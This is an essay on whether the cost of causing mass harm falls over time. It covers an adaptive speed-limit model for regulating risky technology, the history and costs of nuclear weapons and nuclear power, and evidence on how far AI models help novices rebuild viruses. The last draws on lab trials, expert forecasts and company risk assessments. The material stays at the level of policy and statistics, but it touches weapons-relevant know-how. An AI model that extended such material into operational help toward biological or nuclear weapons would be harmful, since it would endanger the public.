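The value of a delay depends almost entirely on what people learn during it. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being good, in which case it produces one unit of benefit in each of the next twenty years, and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 units. Deploying it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100, or 8 units on average. If people wait a year and learn whether the technology is good, they deploy it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 19, or 17.1 units. If they learn nothing and deploy it anyway, waiting is worth 7.1 units, which is less than deploying now.

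In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company in charge of the technology cares more about the upside and less about the downside than society does, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator. They show that the regulator can do well with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period that is adjusted as new information arrives. The company pays nothing while it stays below the cap, and it may not exceed it.

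The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, using only what it knows. The company can then choose any path that stays within the cap. If the company has no private information, the regulator gets exactly the path it wanted. If the company knows more and chooses to go slower than the cap, society benefits, because a company that favors the technology more than everyone else does must have a good reason to hold back. So society does at least as well as under direct control, whatever the company knows and however strong its bias toward the upside, and no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee.

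When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy that both provides that guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to abandon it partway through. A regulator may want to rewrite a tax schedule after a few years, for example, even if it looked sensible at the start. A company that expects the rules to change may behave strategically to influence them.

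The guarantee is against the worst case, so a regulator who knew more about the company could sometimes do better. The regulator also needs its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad, and much of the argument about AI is over that number. The model also assumes that nothing bad happens when the technology is at zero, so it leaves out pathogens that are already cheap to make and getting cheaper. Including them would make waiting more harmful and presumably loosen the cap, by an amount that depends on how much the technology helps against them.

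Koh and Sanguanmoo mostly set aside the possibility that people use the time to make the technology safer, but they show that the result still holds if a bad technology can turn into a good one at some rate as people work on it. They let this rate fall as the technology scales up because they think large-scale harms are harder to fix. A slower pace then gives people more time to work on the problem while it is still tractable, a benefit of delay that the simple growth model leaves out.

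They are cautious about applying any of this. In retrospect, they judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They think the world may still be some way from needing a speed limit on AI, and they leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

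## Nuclear technology: weapons kept scarce, power made costly

The growth model takes the danger at each level of technology as given, so testing step 1 of the falling-cost argument, which claims that mass harm gets cheaper over time, requires historical evidence. Nuclear weapons have the longest record. The bomb has become much cheaper to make since 1945, yet only nine states have it and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group does. People disagree about how much of this is due to restraint. Nuclear technology also shows a downside of restraint, since regulation and public opposition slowed the spread of nuclear power stations.

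### What a bomb costs

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. According to the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, 84% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made enriched uranium and plutonium. These fissile materials can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons, received only 4%.

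In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began testing how hard it was to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever state got the bomb next, started with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use only unclassified literature, and they had to communicate with their supervisors in writing so that nobody's reaction could give them a hint.

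The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took three. By the spring of 1967 Dobson and Selden had a design that they considered credible even without a test, though nobody built it. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the weapons designer James Frank later told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

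The three participants ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, so Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. They also had the laboratory's computers to do their calculations. But like every later country, they had two advantages over the wartime scientists. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of published research on explosives and reactors.

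The experiment didn't make fissile material any easier to get. According to the experiment's report, plutonium was the main expense, with a typical estimate of $60 million to build the facilities and $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people. The construction cost is about 3% of the Manhattan Project's total, even before adjusting for inflation. A small government could have afforded it, but hardly any private group could.

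South Africa's secret program was also held up by a lack of enriched uranium. Its engineers had a device complete except for the uranium by mid-1977, but the country's enrichment plant took another two years to produce enough for one. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the weapons workforce in the early 1980s was about 100 people, only 20 of whom built the devices, with an annual budget of about $3 million. These figures seem to cover only the state arms company that assembled the weapons, not the separate agency that enriched the uranium.

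Secrecy makes a bomb much more expensive. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report to the US Congress, estimated that the cheapest way to make one bomb a year would cost about $200 million for a state that worked openly and faced no international controls. A larger, clandestine program could cost 10 to 50 times as much and might still fail or be discovered. According to *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, Iraq deployed equipment and personnel worth perhaps $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991, with some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and never got a bomb. Some of that money paid for scale and duplication, but controls clearly raised the cost above what the physics alone required.

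The gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it very fast, may have made these estimates obsolete. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the basic 1960s version suits countries with little technical ability. He estimated that a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million, in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent at Oak Ridge.

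The comparison overstates the centrifuge's cost advantage, because Oak Ridge had to try several unproven methods at once and Kemp's figure covers only the plant. Even so, step 1 holds up well here as a claim about cost. If cost had been the main obstacle for states, a drop anywhere near this size should have produced dozens of nuclear powers.

### The forecasts of the 1960s

Many experts expected nuclear weapons to spread. In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, warned President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within a decade. He wrote that more might follow because production costs would fall by a factor of two to five. This was an early version of the falling-cost argument, although he didn't conclude that anyone should hurry to build a protective technology. A month later, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy told reporters that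 he was "haunted" by the prospect of ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*).

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) collects these and many other forecasts. The gloomiest came from Leonard Beaton, a British analyst who had been fairly optimistic until China tested a bomb in 1964.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McNamara, 1963 | At least 8 new nuclear states within ten years | 2 (China and Israel) |
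| Kennedy, 1963 | 10 in total by 1970 | 6 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 15 or 20 in total by 1975 | 7 |
| Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 in total by 1995 | 8 |

The actual figures count Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, from the late 1960s, and India from its first test in 1974. They leave out the Soviet warheads still in Ukraine and Belarus in 1995. There are now nine nuclear-armed states, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

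Yusuf thinks the early forecasters went wrong mainly by looking at technology instead of intentions. They listed the countries that could build a bomb and assumed that most would. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build one had yet resisted the temptation. But two years later Beaton and John Maddox calculated that Canada, which had chosen not to build a bomb, had been capable of it since 1957. Pelopidas (2011) complains in *Oracles of Proliferation* that experts kept treating the steady spread of the bomb as a law of history long after research had challenged the idea.

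Some forecasts erred in the other direction. In August 1949 American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one five days after the report went out. American analysts also underestimated China's progress. So warnings about dangerous technology are not always exaggerated. These forecasters greatly overestimated how many governments would want the bomb, and sometimes underestimated how quickly a determined government could get it.

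### Restraint, difficulty or lack of interest?

Several measures limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognized nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert civilian material to weapons. Supplier countries restrict exports of sensitive equipment. The United States has promised to defend many of its allies, which gives them less reason to want their own bomb, and it threatens sanctions against states that try to build one. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) credits this combination with helping to keep the number of nuclear states at nine, although many more have explored or pursued the bomb.

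*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. However, a government that intends to build a bomb can decline to join, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, so the members may be the states that would have abstained from building one anyway.

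Statistical studies have not settled whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) slows the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 quantitative studies, whose results vary, and whether the data can answer the question at all. Almost every state has joined the treaty, so there are few non-members to compare with members, and they differ in other ways, such as having dangerous neighbors.

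One rival explanation is that the bomb is hard to make, but this fits the first two decades better than the period since. Kemp found that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most of today's developing countries could probably match. Iraq's expensive failure suggests that the bomb is still hard to make, but Iraq was trying several methods at once and hiding all of them.

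Another explanation is that most governments didn't want the bomb. In 1962, Beaton and Maddox assessed ten potential nuclear states and judged that the mood favored the bomb only in China and West Germany. West Germany was seeking an arrangement with its allies and never built its own bomb. Neither did six of the other eight countries, or the other wealthy European states that later forecasters worried about. Nuclear weapons are expensive to maintain, alarm neighboring countries, and are no use in most of the disputes governments have.

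But restraint depends partly on what governments want, and that can change. American intelligence judged in 1960 that the European countries capable of building a bomb would hold off for as long as they could rely on American protection. The 1962 list described India and Israel as inclined not to build the bomb, but both did. South Africa gave up its bombs after Cuban troops began leaving Angola and the Cold War ended. President F. W. de Klerk ordered its six finished devices dismantled in 1990, and South Africa joined the treaty the following year, partly to end its isolation.

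So restraint probably did a good deal to keep nuclear weapons scarce, mostly by changing what governments wanted and what they stood to lose. In the hazard-rate formula, the number of states able to build a bomb rose while the chance that each of them tried stayed low. That is encouraging for advocates of restraint, because it means cheaper weapons don't have to lead to more danger. But the outcome also owes a lot to the actors being states, which have territory to inspect, trade to cut off and governments to bargain with.

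Dissuasion would need a higher success rate with individuals than with states. If 40 states could build a bomb and diplomacy dissuaded 80% of them, eight would go ahead, whereas dissuading 99.9% of 40,000 capable individuals would still leave forty. Terrorists have lacked the bomb mainly because they cannot get fissile material, and Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment removes that barrier. Selden, looking back on his own experiment after the attacks of September 11, 2001, thought a terrorist group could do it, but only with considerable technical skill and resources.

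For eighty years the world has relied on treaties, threats and luck for protection from nuclear weapons. Protective technology has contributed very little, which matters for step 4 of the argument. In the late 1960s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy as many as 7,000 launchers for shooting down missiles. Yusuf reports that it ended up with about 100 around Moscow, after the superpowers agreed to limit such defenses. Each side feared that a good shield would tempt the other to strike first.

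Limiting the number of nuclear states also doesn't make the hazard rate low. Sotos's calculation, in which two leaders are enough to put civilization at risk, would give the same result if the other seven nuclear states had never built a bomb.

### The Khan network and cheaper enrichment

The most serious known failure of export controls began in the Netherlands. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked there in the 1970s for a supplier of Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded in 1971. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan based its enrichment program on them. He later ran a black-market network that sold designs and equipment to Iran and Libya, and reportedly dealt with North Korea. The network operated for years before the United States and its allies exposed it in 2003 and 2004.

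Its customers fared very differently. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes how Britain and the United States persuaded Libya to dismantle its program and ship most of the equipment to America, while Iran continued, insisting its program was peaceful. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The sale of the technology therefore did not decide the outcome by itself, but it saved years of work for any government willing to pay, and each sale left one more country that could teach others.

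According to MIT News, Kemp argues that today's export controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programs even if everyone had obeyed them, because countries could develop the basic machines themselves. He would therefore put more effort into addressing why governments want nuclear weapons. This seems right for states, although controls still buy time. Guarding existing stocks of fissile material remains the best protection against terrorists, who have no centrifuge plants.

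But motives may be getting harder to manage. In 2020, Brewer and colleagues listed several trends that weaken the barriers, including falling trust in American promises, growing rivalry among the great powers, and new ways for countries to evade sanctions. According to Russia Herald's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes the nine nuclear states as relying more on their weapons, which reverses decades of effort to reduce the weapons' role. Restraint has lasted much longer than Kennedy feared, but it needs constant upkeep, and cheaper enrichment leaves less time to respond if the upkeep stops.

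### The price of restraint on nuclear power

The public loses almost nothing by having fewer nuclear weapons, but when there are fewer nuclear power stations, utilities burn more coal and gas, and the smoke kills people. Safety regulation, local opposition, high interest rates and weak demand held back nuclear power, and these deaths are mainly a result of those obstacles rather than of efforts to keep weapons scarce. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nuclear power is still a useful example of what can happen when a society is cautious about a technology with large benefits.

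Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have supplied the electricity that reactors produced, and multiplied that electricity by the deaths each fuel causes per unit. They estimated that nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths over the same period. The death rates came mainly from European studies, so the total is rough, but it would have to be several hundred times too high for nuclear power to have caused more deaths than it prevented.

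That estimate covers only the reactors that people built. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang, 2017) considers the ones they didn't build by extending the trends of the 1950s and 1960s, when reactors were getting cheaper and utilities were ordering more of them every year. It calculates that if those trends had continued, the additional reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015, and nuclear power would cost about a tenth of what it does. These figures are best read as an upper limit on the benefits. Few technologies keep up their early pace for half a century, and manufacturers sold some of the first American plants at a loss to win customers, which makes the early fall in prices look steeper than it was.

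Germany is a cleaner test because it closed working reactors. It shut eight of its seventeen soon after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly data from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They also estimated how much extra pollution people breathed and how many died from it.

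Their 2019 working paper put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 additional deaths annually. This implies a value of nearly $8 million per death, and a different value would change the total. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3–8 billion a year. Even so, they concluded that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident for the phase-out to look worthwhile. The calculation would miss any boost the phase-out gave to political support for wind and solar power.

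It is harder to say how much regulation made reactors expensive in the first place. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly changing American safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. Builders had to tear out finished work and redo it while interest accumulated on their loans. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found much milder increases in many other countries and falling costs in South Korea, so rising costs are not inevitable. Critics replied that the paper's figures left out interest during construction, which is a large part of the cost when a project runs late.

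Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down American cost overruns item by item in a study in the journal *Joule*. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, and safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Poor productivity on site mattered a lot. Regulation may be behind some of this too, since an inspector who stops the work also leaves a crew idle, so it is nearly impossible to separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management. The timing also suggests that regulation was not the only problem. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to much stricter rules.

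The US government is now trying to undo some of the restraint. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also told the commission to reconsider the assumption behind much of its rulebook, that even the smallest dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer. The commission was given until February 2026 to propose the new rules and until November 2026 to finalize them. Supporters expect cheaper reactors, while critics worry that fixed deadlines and White House pressure will weaken the regulator's independence. If Eash-Gates and colleagues are right, faster licensing will help less than supporters hope, because much of the cost arises on the building site.

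The overhaul came 46 years after Three Mile Island, a delay that helps explain why some people fear that a pause in AI would become permanent.

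## Engineered pathogens: what has become cheaper and what has not

The scarcity of fissile material did much to keep nuclear weapons out of private hands. No similar shortage limits biological weapons, because a virus copies itself and thousands of ordinary hospitals, universities and companies own equipment for working with one. People who make the falling-cost argument therefore tend to cite engineered pathogens first.

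An attacker would need information, materials (mainly DNA), hands-on laboratory skill, and an organization that can complete a long project in secret. Information has become far easier to get, and DNA has become far cheaper. Skill has probably become somewhat easier to acquire, and most current research is about how much easier. Hardly anyone has measured how hard it is to run such an organization, and past attempts have mostly failed.

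### Information and DNA

Hanson complained that nobody had shown him a data series for the falling cost of harm, but there is one for DNA. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that the cost of reading a genome had fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. Thorstad quotes and accepts this figure in *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), but rejects the argument Ord bases on it. The cost of writing DNA has fallen more slowly, and Ord put that drop at about a thousandfold over two decades.

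New techniques also spread quickly. CRISPR is a tool for editing genes, and a gene drive spreads an edited gene through a wild population. Ord observed that students were successfully using both in science competitions within two years after the techniques were first used.

The usual historical example of cheap synthesis is horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out. In 2017 it emerged that a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had rebuilt it from mail-order DNA for a reported $100,000. That is 1/200 of Kemp's low estimate for a uranium enrichment plant, and DNA has become cheaper since. But the team also had a working laboratory and long experience with this family of viruses, which buying DNA does not provide.

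In the hazard-rate formula, cheaper DNA raises the number of people able to attack, but it adds only those who were held back by money. A price cut from $100,000 to $1,000 makes no difference to someone who wouldn't know what to do with the DNA.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei granted that genomes are freely available but argued that a web search never supplied certain key steps or much of the practical know-how. AI models now contain a good deal of that know-how. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties.

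AI has progressed on these tests faster than experts expected. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the same test. Most expected it after 2030, but o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, ranks AI models above PhD-level experts at both writing laboratory plans and answering questions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gives the institute's estimate that AI makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with using the internet alone. So information has clearly become easier to get, and AI has sped up this change.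 How many more people can cause harm as a result depends on whether they can carry out the plans.

### Hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by doing something and find hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that a shortage of it helps explain why programs with plenty of money and scientific literature have struggled. If she is right, cheap DNA and accurate answers from a chatbot would help a beginner only a little.

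Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, think the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent engineered pandemics. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They note that about 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, and claim that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills. That last claim is important, but student competitions cannot test it, because the students have teachers, choose harmless projects and need not hide anything.

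Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to a group that had only the internet.

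Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This shows no benefit from AI, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. On the easier task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

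The researchers did this pooling after seeing how few people had finished, so the pooled estimate deserves less trust than the main result. It is still useful for checking claims by AI companies. Amodei wrote that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, AI might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling.

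Both groups of participants rated YouTube the most useful resource. People with AI thought less of its help as the weeks went on, and they may have been right. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND) reanalyzed one of the core tasks using transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Part of the task was to choose the right ingredients from a list, which a person can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right ones. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

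So the success rate at the physical part of the task was perhaps 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%). The 29 may have been more able than the rest, which would make 41% an overestimate. But if bad advice caused many of the failures, better models can remove that cause. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

The trial also gives a reason not to rely on inexperience as a defense. Nine of 153 beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of those nine had no AI. But they had a laboratory, a stock of materials and no need for secrecy. The trial removed most of the material and organizational obstacles in order to measure skill, so its success rates are weak evidence of how often a real plot would work.

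Most forecasters had expected the AI group to do much better. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including 30 superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists overestimated the beginners most, with a median of 40%. This is odd, since they knew the work best, but there were only 17 of them.

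### Organization

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had a great deal of money and several thousand members, including trained chemists and biologists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop, but nobody died. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds.

The Soviet biological weapons program was far larger, with 9,000 scientists at its height, according to a passage from Ord that Thorstad quotes. Thorstad also quotes a weapons expert who admitted that the record is incomplete but concluded that twenty years of work never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Usefulness in battle may be the wrong standard for a terrorist's weapon. A contagious disease that nobody can control is a poor weapon for an army, which wants to choose its targets, but it could still kill millions.

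These groups had enough money and the information available at the time, so something else held them back. One reason is that a plot has to succeed at every stage. If a plot has six stages and a 60% chance of success at each, it works about 5% of the time. Raising the chance at each stage to 70% raises that to 12%. Modest help at every stage can therefore raise the overall odds substantially, while help with only one stage, such as finding information, may do little.

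Secrecy makes all of this harder, because plotters cannot ask an outside expert what went wrong. An AI model could partly replace that expert, but a company that runs the model on its own computers can notice the questions. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them. These cases don't show how many people are trying, but they suggest that AI gives defenders a new place to look. But nobody can monitor what people ask an open-weight model on their own machines.

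AI therefore raises an attacker's chance of success by giving better advice and lowers it by improving detection. I know of no long-run measurement of either effect, and the failures of Aum and the Soviet program are too few and too old to provide one.

### What the 2026 models add

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any earlier model on three biology tests before its limited release in June 2026.

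Anthropic sorts the danger into two levels. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, places that model only at the lower level, a judgment the company holds "with some uncertainty." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same judgment, partly because Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 off the higher level.

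These are a company's judgments about its own products. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR have urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments, develop new tests with third parties and run more tests with human participants. More tests with human participants seem the most useful, because the 2025 trial showed that a high score on a question test is a poor guide to what beginners can do in a laboratory, and newer models have raised the scores again.

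For now, Anthropic's response is to restrict access. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of the company's November model has strong biology safeguards, and organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use the other version. If such safeguards hold, a model can become more capable while giving far fewer additional people the ability to attack than it would without them.

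### Putting numbers into the formula

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the question test. Over a decade, those yearly chances compound to 3% and 14%.

Although o3 had already matched the team, the median estimate of the annual risk was still 0.3%, rather than 1.5%, when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel some months later. It fell to 0.2% once the forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial. The first group had probably overrated the question test as a warning sign. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without. In that case, the median estimate would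 rise to 0.7%.

The 2025 survey also suggests that safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. Its experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated each term of the formula separately for individuals or very small groups trying to start an epidemic. He compared today's risk with the risk in a future where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack.

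| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | People with a science or engineering degree | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able, with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Yearly attempts per million able, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yearly attempts per million able, with AI coaching | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

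He assumed that the authorities would stop some of these people and that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, which allows for anything from almost no change to a disaster within a decade. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower estimates, with medians of 0.1% before the increase and 0.6% after it.

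The higher figure applies only if AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and also helps produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. In the 2025 trial, on which Righetti was one of two senior authors, the AI group finished the core tasks slightly less often than the group without it. By that measure, the models of mid-2025 were far below his threshold.

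### Ability and motive

Righetti estimates that AI coaching increases the number of people able to make a virus elevenfold, but the risk only sevenfold. The risk rises less because he thinks a newcomer is less likely than a biology PhD to attempt an attack with a virus, though Amodei expects the opposite.

Amodei argues that the ability to cause mass harm and the wish to do it may be negatively correlated. Somebody who could release a plague today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill large numbers of strangers, though Amodei names Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, as an exception. A disturbed loner may have the wish but lacks the training and patience. Amodei says AI would break this correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a PhD virologist.

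The effect on the hazard rate could be large. Suppose 100,000 experts are able to attack and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of trying, which gives an average of one attempt per century. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to another 100,000 people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying. Doubling the number of capable people in this way raises the expected number of attempts elevenfold. If the newcomers were ten times less likely to try than the experts, attempts would rise by 10%.

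Nobody knows which argument is closer to the truth. Righetti had very few real cases to work from, and Amodei gives examples but no rates. Both claims could be true, since experts may be less violent than other people but more likely to think of using a virus when they are violent.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that violent people may not want to use biological weapons even if they could. A disease may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. The months of careful work may also require more patience than most disturbed people have. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and organized terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have shown plenty of patience. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he expects the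 danger to add up over millions of people and several years.

He is one of the most prominent people warning about cheap pathogens, but his view of defense gives the falling-cost argument less support. He wants AI to help develop vaccines, air disinfection and early detection, but he expects them to give only limited protection for now, because a disease spreads by itself while a response takes time to organize. Until that changes, he would rely mainly on preventing misuse.

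### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020, according to the terms quoted in UnHerd.

Covid-19 easily caused enough casualties within the bet's time limit, so the outcome depends on where the virus came from. Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory, which would make it a bioerror, and Pinker wins if it passed to people from animals. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origin, mostly with low confidence. The bet was still open when UnHerd wrote about it, about eighteen months into the pandemic. In June 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) returned to the bet under a headline asking whether it was time to decide a winner.

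Settling the bet between Rees and Pinker would reveal less about the falling-cost argument than the bet's fame suggests. If the yearly chance of such an event were 1%, Pinker would still win a four-year bet about 96% of the time, so a win for him would barely help us tell a serious risk from a tiny one. A win for Rees would show that accidents can kill on this scale, but the formula for deliberate attacks doesn't cover accidents, which need no malicious person. The risk of accidents depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how careful they are, and speeding up all of biology could easily increase it.

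### From an epidemic to extinction

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over roughly the next century, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. Thorstad thinks neither figure has enough support, and he objects to the higher one because Ord mostly gives evidence of lesser dangers.

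Ord describes laboratory leaks, for instance, and experiments that made a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Thorstad replies that a thousand-page report on such research for the US government modeled at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Diseases have also rarely wiped out species, and the fossil record contains only one confirmed case among mammals, a rat on Christmas Island. Thorstad cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any real bioterrorist attack to use a mediocre strain and crude delivery methods.

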